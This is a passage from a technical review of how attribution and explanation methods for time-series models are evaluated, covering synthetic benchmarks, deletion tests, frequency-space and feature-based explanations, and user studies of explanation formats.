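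Liu and colleagues suggest testing methods on an artificial copy of the real table, to stay closer to the data at hand. For a wine-quality table, they generated bell-curve features with the same correlations as the 11 real measurements and took each label from the most similar real wines. For a decision tree trained on the copy, the correlation with the true conditional Shapley values was 0.945 for shapr, 0.825 for SHAP and 0.745 for LIME. The quality of the copy depends on how well its assumptions fit the data. Bell curves might suit chemical measurements, but a credit table with skewed incomes, categories and many zeros would need a different generator.

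## Do saliency maps find the right sensor at the right moment?

A recording with C channels and T time steps gets C × T attribution scores, so its heatmap can highlight the right time steps in the wrong channel. *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series* (Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2024) uses data for which both the time and the channel matter. The recordings track people lifting a weight overhead, and a classifier labels each lift as normal, asymmetrical, reduced in range or arched. Eight channels record the heights of the wrists, elbows, shoulders and hips over 161 time steps, so each lift gets 1,288 scores.

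Suppose the classifier labels a lift asymmetrical because the left wrist lagged near the top. A heatmap that highlights all eight channels at that point shows the right moment, but the lifter can't tell from it which arm to work on.

### Fifty channels and fifty time steps

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first systematic test of this problem. Its artificial recordings have 50 channels and 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells. Each starts as noise or an artificial signal such as a wave. In most of the datasets, the experimenters then add 1 to a chosen set of cells for one class and subtract 1 for the other. These informative cells may form a fixed block, a block that moves between recordings, a few time steps across most channels, or a few channels across most time steps. Combining ten such layouts with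 seven kinds of background gives 70 datasets.

They trained recurrent networks (which read a recording one step at a time), a convolutional network that slides its filters along the time axis, and a transformer. They explained the models with ten attribution methods and used random scores as a control. The reported results come from models with more than 95% accuracy.

Because the informative cells are known, we can calculate a heatmap's precision (how much of what it marks is informative) and recall (how much of the informative part it marks). Suppose 10 of 50 channels are informative for 5 time steps, which makes 50 informative cells. A heatmap that marks every channel at those steps marks 250 cells, so its recall is 100% but its precision is only 20%. If we check only whether it marks the right time steps, both are 100%. Ismail and colleagues also weight each cell by its score, so faint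 marks count less than strong ones.

The real heatmaps failed in much the same way as this example. They often highlighted the informative time steps but marked most of the channels at those steps, regardless of what those channels contained. The type of network affected precision and recall more than the attribution method did. For an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, removing the input values with the highest scores did not clearly lower accuracy more than removing random ones.

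Ismail and colleagues also found that the methods with the steepest falls in accuracy usually had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep fall didn't mean that a heatmap had marked the right cells. Off-manifold inputs can't explain this, because the researchers replaced the removed values with new draws from the distribution that generated them.

They do not establish what causes the channel errors. The first layer probably contributes, because in these networks it usually sums all the channels at each moment using weights that stay the same over time. If the output depends strongly on that sum at some moment, the gradient is large for every channel with a large weight, including channels that are informative only in other recordings. An image network, whose small filters cover only neighbouring cells, gave accurate heatmaps for the same kind of data. The convolutional network for time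 series also gave accurate heatmaps with one channel, but they were harder to read with even two.

Some of the missed cells may be ones the model does not use. In the larger blocks, at least 875 cells are informative. If the background is independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, a model that adds up only three of those cells classifies about 96% of recordings correctly. A faithful heatmap of that model would mark only those three cells and have almost no recall. Low precision is more likely to be an error in the map, although a network may also respond to some uninformative cells that it happened to fit in training.

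### Scoring the moment before the channel

Since the heatmaps were better at finding moments than channels, Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring the two separately. Their method, temporal saliency rescaling, works on top of any attribution method:

1. Compute the ordinary heatmap.
2. For each time step, set all the channels to zero at that step and compute the heatmap again. Add up the absolute changes in all the scores. The total is the step's time score.
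3. For each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, set one channel at a time to zero and add up the changes in the same way. This gives the channel scores. At all other steps, the channel scores are zero.
4. Multiply the time score by the channel score to get the final score of each cell.

With the convolutional network, rescaling the gradient raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 for fixed blocks and from 0.225 to 0.335 for moving ones. The best standard method in the same comparison reached 0.344 and 0.288. The gains are useful but moderate, and they require a lot of computation. A recording with 50 channels and 50 steps can need up to 2,550 additional heatmaps if every step passes the threshold.

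The method can also fail because it measures changes in the heatmap instead of changes in the model's output. If the model is a weighted sum, its gradient is the same for every input, so setting a cell to zero doesn't change a gradient heatmap, and every rescaled score is zero. Starting from Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero avoids this, because setting a cell to zero also sets its own score to zero.

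Implementers also have to choose between two versions of step 3. The algorithm's description masks a channel at one time step, but its formula sets the channel to zero for the whole recording. With the formula, each channel gets the same score at every time step that passes the threshold. If the left wrist mattered at the start of a lift and the right wrist at the end, the product would mark both wrists at both moments.

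### Scoring longer pieces of a channel

Serramazza and colleagues take a simpler approach. They divide each channel into 5, 10, 15 or 20 equal chunks and give all the values in a chunk the same score. With ten chunks per channel, a lift has 80 chunks instead of 1,288 cells, and ablation needs one altered input per chunk. Removing a whole chunk also erases more of the evidence that neighbouring samples share. But the heatmap can't locate anything more precisely than a tenth of the lift.

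They also tried chunks that covered all channels at once, which gave poor results. Such chunks give every channel the same score at a given moment, which is close to the mistake Ismail and colleagues had found in ordinary heatmaps.

Their main purpose was to examine InterpretTime, an existing procedure for ranking attribution methods on recordings with several channels. InterpretTime replaces the highest-scored values with random noise and measures how far the model's score falls. Serramazza and colleagues reproduced its published results but found that its rankings failed on some datasets. They identify three assumptions behind it:

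- The model's training data included recordings with added noise.
- Noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 is adequate for every dataset.
- Only positive scores matter for the ranking.

The second assumption is risky when channels have different units. If one channel varies by hundreds and another by hundredths, the same noise barely changes the first and overwhelms the second. The third assumption means the procedure never checks whether an explanation correctly identified evidence against the predicted class.

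Serramazza and colleagues compared methods on an artificial dataset and three real ones, of overhead lifts, jumps and ECGs. Shapley values and feature ablation worked well across datasets and classifiers, and outperformed gradient methods. Some of this advantage may come from dividing the input into chunks, which suits methods that remove parts of the input. A fairer comparison would average the gradient scores over the same chunks.

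They then used the best explanations to choose channels, and found that classifiers could become more accurate with much less data. This is useful in practice, but like ROAR, the experiment tests whether the chosen channels are informative, not whether the original model used them.

Sometimes researchers only want to know which sensor a model relies on overall. *Explaining, Analyzing, and Probing Representations of Self-Supervised Learning Models* (2023) adds up the absolute scores of each accelerometer and gyroscope channel over time, for recordings of activities such as jumping and jogging. By these totals, a network trained on labelled recordings relied mostly on the accelerometer, while SimCLR, a network that first learned from unlabelled recordings, gave more weight to the gyroscope.

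Those totals came from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by the output of Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues found with images that Guided Backpropagation can give similar results for trained and random networks, so the difference between the sensors needs a separate check. One could swap the gyroscope signals between recordings and see whether SimCLR's accuracy falls more than the other network's.

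### Nine methods and an electric screwdriver

*Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler and colleagues, 2025) compares nine attribution methods on six real datasets, using two kinds of convolutional network, and rates the methods on five properties. The table shows which methods stood out on each property, with scores averaged over the datasets.

| Property | Test | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Alter the 20% of values with the highest scores | Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients |
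| Sanity | Randomise the network's weights; the heatmap should change | Gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP | Layer-wise relevance propagation, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM |
| Inter-class sensitivity | Explain the most and least likely classes; the heatmaps should differ | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation |
| Robustness | Measure max-sensitivity | Layer-wise relevance propagation, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, KernelSHAP | Gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME |
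| Stability within a class | Compare the heatmaps of recordings from the same class | Guided Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad, LIME, KernelSHAP |

No method did well on everything, and faithfulness results depended on how the test removed values. Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM led when the test altered scattered high-scoring values, but did comparatively badly when it altered continuous stretches. *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2023) similarly reports that all the explanations it examined on five real datasets were inconsistent or unstable to some extent.

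Löffler and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness and sanity first, then inter-class sensitivity and robustness, and finally stability within a class. In their worked example, a convolutional network that detects engine faults in the FordB dataset, this procedure leaves only the plain gradient and LIME.

That choice is less well supported than it seems. Random scores got 0.57 on the faithfulness test in the same example, and Löffler and colleagues take this as a sign that the test isn't entirely reliable there. When Baer and colleagues tested other networks on four datasets, including FordB, the plain gradient often ranked time points no better than chance, while occlusion and Integrated Gradients tended to do best. Their test may have disadvantaged the gradient, because slopes poorly predict the effect of resetting a value, especially in a standardised signal, where about half the values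 are negative.

These results also provide little evidence about whether heatmaps identify the right channel, because five of the six datasets have only one. The exception, a collection of hand signals called NATOPS, was the hardest to explain on the faithfulness test.

An earlier version of the study used recordings from an electric screwdriver, with nine sensor channels, three each for acceleration, rotation and magnetic field. The model had to label every moment of the recording with the current activity, and the study measured directly whether the heatmap was strong during each labelled activity. For a convolutional network with 83% accuracy, Grad-CAM matched the labelled stretches almost perfectly, and the other methods matched them only marginally. No method worked reliably for a recurrent network, although its accuracy was slightly higher, at 85%.

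Grad-CAM's success here is weaker evidence than it seems. A moment counted as marked if any of the nine channels had a high enough score, so the test didn't measure whether the channel was right. It also measured only recall, so a heatmap with the same colour everywhere would have counted as marking every moment and would have done as well as the model's own labels allowed. Grad-CAM produces broad, smooth heatmaps, which suit such a test.

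Ismail and colleagues found that the type of network mattered most, whereas Löffler and colleagues found little difference between the two networks they compared. These findings are compatible because Löffler and colleagues' two networks were both convolutional, and both studies had trouble explaining recurrent networks.

### When a deletion test contradicts the known answer

Neighbouring samples weaken deletion tests on signals just as they weaken ablation. An explanation that correctly marks scattered samples may look unfaithful until the test has removed many of them.

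The replacement can also resemble one of the classes, as when a flat segment looks like a healthy machine. Baer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain the results of an earlier comparison of 16 replacement rules. In most of the datasets, no rule changed the predicted class of more than 60% of the recordings.

Real data can't show whether an explanation is actually worse for one class or the test makes it look worse. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) uses generated recordings to separate the two. Each recording has one channel and 150 time steps, and contains background noise and one pattern (a raised level, a pulse, a wave or a ramp) at a random position. In four datasets the pattern is twice as tall in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it is twice as long.

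They explained two kinds of network with the gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. They then measured how well the scores located the pattern, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and ran a deletion test that compared removing the highest-ranked inputs with removing the lowest-ranked ones. The location score was better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but the deletion test gave better results for class 0 in six of them.

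For example, these are the results for occlusion when one of the networks had to tell tall waves from short ones and the deletion test replaced values with zero:

| Measure (high is better) | Class 0, short wave | Class 1, tall wave |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the wave | 0.308 | **0.681** |
| Deletion test | **0.561** | 0.231 |

The explanations score better for short waves on the deletion test, but worse when compared with the waves' known locations. Across datasets and classes, the rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.291. Baer and colleagues conclude that deletion tests don't reliably show whether an explanation identifies the region that distinguishes the classes.

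The deletion tests may still have been right about the model. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that a network may detect a raised level from its edges alone. A faithful heatmap would then mark the edges and get a low location score.

Standardisation may have caused another problem. If the experimenters standardised each recording separately, a tall wave would have raised the recording's spread, and dividing by that spread would have shrunk the background noise. For the waves in the table, the background would have a standard deviation of about 0.91 in class 0 and 0.75 in class 1. A network could use that difference, and a faithful heatmap would then mark cells that the benchmark counts as wrong. So even when experimenters generate the data themselves, they may not know where all the evidence is. Testing whether a network can classify the recordings with the pattern cut out would show whether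 this benchmark has the problem.

### Which past values drive a forecast?

A forecasting model predicts many future values rather than a single class, and each value may depend on different parts of the past. In *NVExplain*, Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) tested explanations of MOMENT, a forecasting model that took 512 past time steps as input. The explanations scored the latest 128 of these steps, called lags, for each of 72 future steps.

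Their test replaces the highest-scored lags with the average value of each channel. A future step passes if its forecast changes by at least a minimum percentage, and by clearly more than when random or low-scored lags are replaced. The table gives the percentage of future steps that pass. TimeSHAP is a version of SHAP for sequences, and semantic flow is Li and colleagues' new method.

| Method | Weather | Flu-like illness | Exchange rates | Electrical transformer |
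|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic flow | **96.3** | 67.1 | **88.9** | **99.1** |
| TimeSHAP | 64.8 | 44.4 | 67.6 | **99.1** |
| Integrated Gradients | 48.5 | **76.1** | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| Attention weights | 54.2 | 15.6 | 13.3 | 21.8 |
| Random | 7.4 | 17.0 | 17.3 | 13.9 |

TimeSHAP beats Integrated Gradients on the transformer and weather data but loses to it on the illness and exchange-rate data. The gaps range from 15 to 32 percentage points, although the forecasting model is the same throughout. A benchmark on exchange rates would therefore have been a poor guide to choosing between the two methods for weather forecasting. Attention weights did slightly worse than random scores on the illness and exchange-rate data but beat Integrated Gradients on the weather data.

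Semantic flow measures how much the model's internal representation changes as the input window moves forward one step. It scores each lag by adding up these changes over the past, giving older ones less weight. It ran faster than the two standard methods, taking about 15 seconds on the weather data compared with 133 for TimeSHAP and 259 for Integrated Gradients. It scores lags but not channels, and Li and colleagues leave combining the two to future work.

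Semantic flow's high pass rates may come from the way it calculates scores. In the published formula, each lag's score is the previous lag's score plus an amount that can't be negative. The scores therefore never decrease along the list of lags, whatever the model or the recording, and the test uses only their order. Li and colleagues' example heatmap is strongest for recent lags, so in this test the method is probably equivalent to a fixed rule that the latest values matter most. That rule may well be true of weather forecasts, but it needs no access to the model. Adding it as a control, next to the random scores, would show whether semantic flow finds anything beyond this rule.

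## Are named numeric features more faithful than heatmaps for sensor models?

A heatmap gives its scores to individual moments, but some models respond to a property of the whole recording. Suppose a factory model warns of a failing bearing when its temperature is climbing, and its output is the slope of the best straight line through five hourly readings:

f(x) = (−2x₁ − x₂ + x₄ + 2x₅) / 10.

Today's readings are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 degrees above room temperature, so the output is 1 degree per hour. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the same scores for this model because it is a weighted sum. With a baseline of zero, the five scores are (−0.2, −0.2, 0, 0.4, 1). With the average reading of 3 as the baseline, they are (0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.4).

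Both lists are correct and add up to 1. But the last hour seems to account for the whole warning in one list, while in the other the first and last hours count equally. An engineer couldn't learn from either list that the temperature is rising. One named feature, "slope: 1 degree per hour", with a score of 1, describes this model completely.

The same happens with frequency, as in Kechris and colleagues' network for slow and fast waves. *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations* notes that heatmaps of time series often show high scores next to irrelevant points. Some of these patterns may be errors, but a correct heatmap can look much the same. For example, if a model measures the strength of a vibration, scores computed against a baseline of zero are high at the wave's peaks and fall to zero wherever the wave crosses zero.

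### Patterns without a place in time

Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series*, use the term "latent features" for properties such as a dominant frequency or a trend. They extended their tests in *What about the Latent Space?* (2023), which uses artificial signals made by adding sine waves. In four of its ten experiments, the class depends on a short pattern at the beginning, middle or end of the signal, or at a random position. In the other six, it depends on the frequency, the height of the dominant wave, or its phase (where in its cycle the wave starts).

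The study trained six kinds of network and applied methods including Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and LIME. The heatmaps were not interpretable when the class depended on a latent feature. Inaccurate models can't be the reason for frequency and wave height, because the networks classified 91% to 97% of signals correctly by frequency and 92% to 100% by height. For phase, however, two of the recurrent networks reached only 52% and 54%, hardly better than guessing between two classes, so a poor heatmap for either is weak evidence about the explanation method.

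The study also used bearing vibration recordings from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU), on which three of the networks were 98% to 99.9% accurate. A damaged bearing knocks each time a ball rolls over the defect, and the time between knocks helps engineers work out which part is damaged. Even if a heatmap marked every knock correctly, the reader would still have to measure the time between them.

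*What about the Latent Space?* recommends looking at several heatmaps first. If they mark one stretch of the recording, the model has probably found a short pattern. If they make no sense, it may help to compare the recording with a similar one from the other class. In the experiments, this comparison clearly showed differences in wave height and phase. When engineers already know which latent features matter, the study suggests calculating those features first and training the model on them.

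### Explaining the same model in another space

It is also possible to keep the model and change what the scores refer to. Rezaei and Liu (2025), in *Explanation Space*, do this in three steps:

1. Convert the recording x into another form, z = F(x), using a conversion that someone can reverse exactly. The Fourier transform, for example, gives the strength and phase of each frequency.
2. Put the reverse conversion in front of the model, so that the combined model is M′(z) = M(F⁻¹(z)).
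3. Explain M′ at z with any existing attribution method.

The combined model gives the same outputs as the original without retraining. Kechris and colleagues similarly extended Integrated Gradients to frequencies, which required a version that handles complex numbers. *FreqRISE* (2025) masks frequencies instead of points in time.

Kechris and colleagues applied feature attribution to a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor, which measures blood flow with light. In one recording, the estimate was wrong by less than 1 beat per minute, and the highest attribution scores were at the heart's frequency and twice that frequency. In another, the estimate was wrong by 27 beats per minute, and the highest scores were at frequencies unrelated to the heart. The two cases are harder to tell apart on a heatmap over time, because the signal at every moment mixes the pulse with interference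 such as arm movement.

They also split an artificial time series into a trend and a repeating seasonal pattern, then used these two components to explain forecasts by TimesFM, a large forecasting model. For the next step, the trend contributed 7.5 units and the seasonal pattern contributed −1.96. For a forecast further ahead, the trend's contribution was 21% off its true value and the seasonal pattern's was 5% off, so most of the error came from the trend. A developer could use that information to improve the model, whereas the heatmap over time mostly highlighted the latest inputs.

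Rezaei and Liu tested faithfulness by setting all features with non-negligible scores to zero and counting how often the predicted class changed. They also included two other spaces, one that replaces each value with its change from the previous value and one that shifts the recording so that its lowest value is zero. The table shows the percentage of predictions that changed for one network explained with DeepLIFT.

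| Dataset | Time | Frequency | Differences | Lowest value at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA (engine noise) | 52 | **97** | 51 | 51 |
| ECG5000 (heartbeats) | 4 | 44 | **100** | **100** |
| GunPoint (hand movements) | 50 | **68** | 64 | 48 |
| ElectricDevices (power use) | **100** | 98 | 99 | 67 |

The large advantage that frequencies seem to have in the FordA row depends on a suspicious figure of 52% for time. FordA has two classes of about equal size, and seven of the nine attribution methods got 51% or 52% in the time space. We would expect this if the test flattened nearly the whole recording and the network then gave every flat line the same class. The figure would then depend very little on which moments each method had ranked highest. Separately, the frequency scores were concentrated on fewer features than the time scores.

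On ECG5000, the time space and the space that shifts the lowest value to zero both score individual moments, though the second adds one number to store the shift. The share of changed predictions rises from 4% in the first to 100% in the second, even though only the meaning of zero differs. A change of space can therefore improve the result just by changing the baseline and the removal operator.

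The features that give the best results aren't always easier to understand either. Kechris and colleagues removed highly ranked features and added up the changes in prediction, so a higher total is better. On PAM, a physical activity dataset, the total was 0.207 for frequencies, 0.463 for TIMING (a version of Integrated Gradients that scores moments in time) and 1.183 for the cepstrum, which is computed by transforming the logarithm of the spectrum. Few readers would find a cepstral coefficient easier to understand than a voltage. On Wafer, a semiconductor manufacturing dataset, frequencies had the highest total of the three at 0.772 and the cepstrum had the lowest at 0.244.

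### Which numbers did the model actually receive?

An explanation that lists numeric features may or may not list the model's inputs:

| What the model reads | What the explanation scores | What to check besides the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric summaries of the signal | The same summaries | Whether their names describe the calculations accurately |
| The raw signal | Summaries calculated for the explanation | How well they reproduce the model's behaviour |
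| An image made from the signal | Pixels | What the conversion lost, and which part of the signal each pixel covers |

Many vibration models take as inputs quantities such as the root mean square, which measures overall strength, and kurtosis, which measures how spiky the signal is. ECG models may use the lengths of intervals between waves. For these models, an attribution can score only the named features.

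*Learning Predictive and Interpretable Timeseries Summaries from ICU Data* (Johnson, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2021) describes such a model for intensive care. It uses 28 vital signs and laboratory results, recorded hourly for a day, to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The model calculates 13 summaries of each measurement, including its slope and the share of time it spends above a threshold. A logistic regression then combines these summaries with the latest readings and facts such as age. Because a logistic regression adds up its inputs' effects on the log-odds, each input's contribution can be calculated exactly. The researchers report that the model predicted about as well as deep networks on data from 11,035 patients.

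Even here, a short feature name can mislead. The training procedure chooses how many hours each summary covers, so "falling blood pressure" might mean over the last six hours or the whole day. The threshold is also gradual, and a reading exactly on it counts as half above. Readers need these definitions to interpret Johnson and colleagues' explanations exactly.

One event can also change several features. Suppose a vibration signal has 100 samples that alternate between 1 and −1, so its root mean square and kurtosis are both 1. If a knock replaces one sample with 10, the root mean square rises to 1.4 and the kurtosis to about 25. A model that uses both features may be reacting only to the knock, but the explanation splits the knock's effect between them. Resetting only the kurtosis could also create an off-manifold input.

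A network that takes raw vibration as input never receives a kurtosis value. If an engineer calculates kurtosis afterwards and says the network flagged a machine because the value was high, that explanation is a hypothesis about how the network responds. One way to test it is to make the signal spikier while keeping its strength and frequencies as similar as possible, then check whether the output changes as predicted.

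A common shortcut is to fit a simple model that predicts the network's output from named features, then explain the simple model. The attribution scores then have to be reported with the simple model's error. If the features account for 70% of the variation in the network's output, even perfect scores for the simple model leave the other 30% unexplained.

**Signals turned into images.** Some networks take a picture of the trace as input, and others take a spectrogram, an image with time on one axis and frequency on the other. A spectrogram pixel at least has a physical meaning, such as the energy near 30 Hz between one and two seconds into the recording. But a spectrogram computed with half-second windows can't separate frequencies much less than 2 Hz apart, and most spectrograms discard the phase. The model can't use this missing information, and its heatmap can't locate anything more precisely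 than the image does.

Drawing the trace as a picture loses information in other ways. If software shrinks a 10-second ECG recorded at 500 samples per second to 224 pixels across, each column covers about 22 samples. Grad-CAM is coarser still because many image networks end with a grid only 7 cells wide. Each cell then covers about 1.4 seconds, which is longer than one heartbeat at 60 beats per minute.

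### How GRAIL scores regions, features and patients

GRAIL, the method by Menadjiev and colleagues, explains networks that read the raw signal. It uses named features but also keeps track of what they leave out:

1. **Divide the signal into regions.** For an ECG, cardiologists' annotations mark the P wave, the QRS complex, the T wave and the stretches between them. Without annotations, software looks for boundaries itself.
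2. **Describe each region with a few features.** The general set includes its level, trend, variability, and the height and position of its main peak. A version for ECGs uses quantities such as QRS width.
3. **Generate replacements.** When GRAIL treats a feature as absent, it draws a value from reference recordings, by default those of normal cases. A statistical model then generates a new stretch of signal that fits this value, the features still present and the signal on either side.
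4. **Calculate Owen values.** These are Shapley values that keep each region's features together when the method switches them on. Three regions with two features each have 720 possible orders of switching, but only 48 keep every region together. The scores of a region's features add up to the score of the region.
5. **Score the remainder.** A few features can't reproduce the exact shape of a QRS complex, so even a signal rebuilt from all of them may give a different output. GRAIL calls this difference the residual. It then adds one more feature per region, which restores the leftover shape exactly, and the scores satisfy completeness.

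The generator uses random numbers, so GRAIL keeps them the same before and after switching each feature. Otherwise a new random draw could also change the output.

In the explanation for one abnormal heartbeat, the QRS complex contributed a total of 5.70 units of log-odds, of which 4.16 came from its raised level, 4.9 standard deviations from normal. A doctor can check that level on the trace more easily than a patch of colour on a heatmap.

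GRAIL also scores facts about the patient on the same scale. Menadjiev and colleagues used this to examine a network that detects left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, from an ECG and the patient's age and sex. Doctors diagnose the condition from an ECG chiefly by QRS voltage. The mean absolute scores over 40 cases were 1.66 for age, 1.43 for the QRS complex and 0.24 for sex. Age had the highest score in 25 of the cases.

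As a check, resetting only the age to a typical value changed the log-odds by an average of 1.15, roughly in line with age's average signed score of 1.27. A heatmap over the ECG alone could not have shown the influence of age, however accurately it scored the voltages.

Another test used artificial data with a covariate that carried no information. Its signed scores averaged 0.06, close to zero, but their absolute values averaged 0.25, half the average for the most useful covariate, so it still received noticeable scores in individual explanations. The network may have learned to react to it, or the scores may be noisy.

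### Two tests with opposite winners

Menadjiev and colleagues compared GRAIL with 12 other methods on six datasets. They removed one region at a time and calculated the rank correlation between the regions' scores and the changes in output. In one version of the test, they replaced each region with generated signal, as GRAIL does, and in the other they spliced in a conventional replacement. The table shows the results for GRAIL's main version and the best of the other 12 methods in each test.

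| Dataset | Generated: GRAIL | Generated: best other | Conventional: GRAIL | Conventional: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial signals | **0.872** | −0.114 | −0.184 | **0.568** |
| Artificial signals with covariates | **0.921** | 0.646 | 0.219 | **0.385** |
| ECG, single heartbeats | **0.828** | 0.662 | 0.374 | **0.517** |
| ECG, hypertrophy | **0.657** | 0.463 | 0.535 | **0.611** |
| FordA | **0.864** | 0.093 | 0.048 | **0.410** |
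| Wafer | **0.542** | 0.113 | −0.079 | **0.335** |

GRAIL beats every other method on every dataset with generated replacements, but leads on none with conventional ones. On FordA, all 12 other methods beat it when the replacements are conventional. One of them is WindowSHAP, which scores fixed or adaptive windows of the signal and whose fixed version reached 0.386.

According to the paper's own, more favourable summary, GRAIL "still wins on real data" under the kind of removal that the other methods use. The detailed discussion compares it with only two similar methods on single heartbeats, where it came 0.028 behind one and 0.039 ahead of the other. In the full results for the same heartbeats, eight of the 12 methods did better than GRAIL.

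Menadjiev and colleagues report both results because neither test is neutral. The generated version makes the same kind of change that GRAIL used to calculate its scores, so it favours GRAIL, much as single removals favour ablation. The conventional version is closer to how most of the other methods work.

The figures also don't directly compare named features with heatmaps. The researchers gave the other methods the same regions as GRAIL's main version, so the test ranked all the explanations by region and didn't use GRAIL's named features separately. The results mainly show the effect of different ways of removing a region. They also depend on the annotations. When GRAIL had to find the heartbeat regions itself, its result in the generated test fell from 0.828 to 0.496, below ten of the 12 methods that had the annotated regions.

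FordA also shows that little of a "semantic" explanation may have a meaningful name. Its regions have no accepted names, unlike the waves of an ECG. With the generator that achieved 0.864, only 18% of the total attribution went to named features such as level and trend, and the rest went to the leftover shapes. A rougher generator raised the named share to about half but lowered faithfulness to 0.790. An engineer might reasonably prefer the second explanation, provided that the report also shows the unnamed half.

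In a separate comparison on the artificial signals, another generator, a small neural network, gave more balanced results. It scored 0.610 with generated replacements and 0.335 with conventional ones, while the standard generator scored 0.662 and −0.092. Menadjiev and colleagues prefer the standard generator partly because the learned one blurs the distinction between the two tests. But for a user who doesn't know which replacement is right, a large gain on one test seems worth a small loss on the other.

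### Removing 3% of the features is not always the same test

Kechris and colleagues used their heart-rate network for a more direct comparison. They ranked frequencies with one explanation and time points with another, removed the same percentage of each, and measured how much the estimated heart rate changed. The table gives the average change across 15 people, in beats per minute.

| Share removed | Highest-scored frequencies | Highest-scored time points | Random frequencies |
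|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | **66.4** | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| 25% | **133.6** | 50.9 | 37.0 |
| 50% | **127.1** | 104.8 | 68.3 |

The reverse test was consistent with this. Keeping only the top 3.1% of frequencies moved the estimate by 38 beats per minute, compared with 95 for the top 3.1% of time points.

These results support the frequency scores, because when the smallest share was removed, removing the highest-scored frequencies had almost eight times the effect of removing random ones. They don't show that the frequency explanation was six or seven times as faithful as the time explanation. A clean pulse signal consists mainly of two frequencies, so removing 3% of the frequencies can erase nearly all of it, while removing 3% of the time points leaves most of every heartbeat in place.

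The mismatch can be large even for a simple wave. If a recording of 256 samples contains one pure frequency, removing that frequency removes all of the signal's energy. Setting the eight most extreme samples to zero also changes 3.1% of the features but removes only about 6% of the energy, so even a perfect ranking of the samples would look weak by comparison.

Short lists of summary features have the same advantage over heatmaps. Resetting one of ten features changes a tenth of the model's inputs, and that feature may summarise the entire recording. In a heatmap with 5,000 time points, one point is only 0.02% of the inputs, and its neighbours contain almost the same information. A random ranking also has a one in ten chance of putting the most important of ten features first, compared with one in 5,000 for the time points, so each kind of explanation needs its own random control. The heart-rate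 comparison had a random control for frequencies but not for time points.

Kechris and colleagues tested feature scores for a network that detects epileptic seizures. They split brain recordings into separate sources and removed the source with the highest score, which changed the predicted probability of a seizure by 0.178. Removing a random source, which is a suitable control, changed it by only 0.008. This is good evidence that the network used the sources that scored highly, but the test didn't compare the scores with a heatmap.

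A fair comparison would test both explanations with the same alterations to the recording. For an ECG network, the tester could replace every QRS complex with a normal one, run the network and record the change in its output. For the heatmap, the predicted change is the sum of the scores within those complexes. For the feature list, it is the sum of the QRS feature scores, including any score for shape that the named features leave out. Both sets of scores need the same normal complexes as their baseline. Repeating this for the other waves, and for several waves together, gives each explanation an infidelity in the same units.

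The alterations also have to include changes that the named features don't cover. For example, the tester could add the 50 Hz hum that mains electricity often leaves in an ECG. A feature list containing only intervals and wave heights that the hum barely alters would predict almost no change in the network's output, even if the hum reversed the diagnosis.

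## Do people understand a model better from numbers, charts or heatmaps?

Two explanations can do equally well on every faithfulness test and still differ in what a reader learns from them. An engineer could receive the pump's scores as a list of numbers, a bar chart, a coloured trace or a paragraph of text. Researchers who compare such formats measure which one people prefer, how well people think they understand the model, or how well they do when tested. The usual test is forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output from the explanation.

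The evidence is scattered across different types of data and formats. The best-controlled experiment on signals used only heatmaps, a large experiment on tabular data used only charts, and the most direct comparisons between formats used text data.

### Preference and trust are poor guides

In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues showed 455 online workers pairs of explanations and asked which was better. The explanations were for networks that classified photographs, tweets, spoken words and ECG heartbeats, but not tabular data. For heartbeats, people chose explanation by example, which shows similar recordings from the training data, 85% of the times it was offered. They chose Grad-CAM++ (a refinement of Grad-CAM) 42% of the time, a gradient heatmap 40% and SHAP 33%. For tweets, they most often chose LIME with coloured words, at 70%.

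These results are now mostly of historical interest, and they show only which explanations people preferred. Nobody tested whether the preferred explanations helped people predict anything, and probably few of the participants knew how to read an ECG. Jeyakumar and colleagues noticed that the heatmaps sometimes marked flat stretches of the ECG instead of the spikes, which may have put people off. If the network did rely on the flat stretches, those heatmaps were faithful, and people may have rejected them for showing what the network used.

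Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, measured participants' opinions and abilities in the same experiment. They showed 166 computing graduates heatmaps of photographs, using Grad-CAM for one group, Guided Backpropagation for another and LIME for the third. Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups, but performance differed slightly. When participants estimated how accurate the network was on a class of photographs, they were off by an average of 18 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20 with Guided Backpropagation and 21 with LIME.

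A developer who chose a heatmap using the seven automatic measures would not have chosen the one that helped people most. Guided Backpropagation had the best result on four of them, including the deletion test, although it had failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests.

Photographs are also a special case because anyone can see that a picture is blurred or that a bird is half hidden, and can guess from this whether the network will get it right. Most people can't judge a vibration trace this way.

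### Can people use a correct heatmap?

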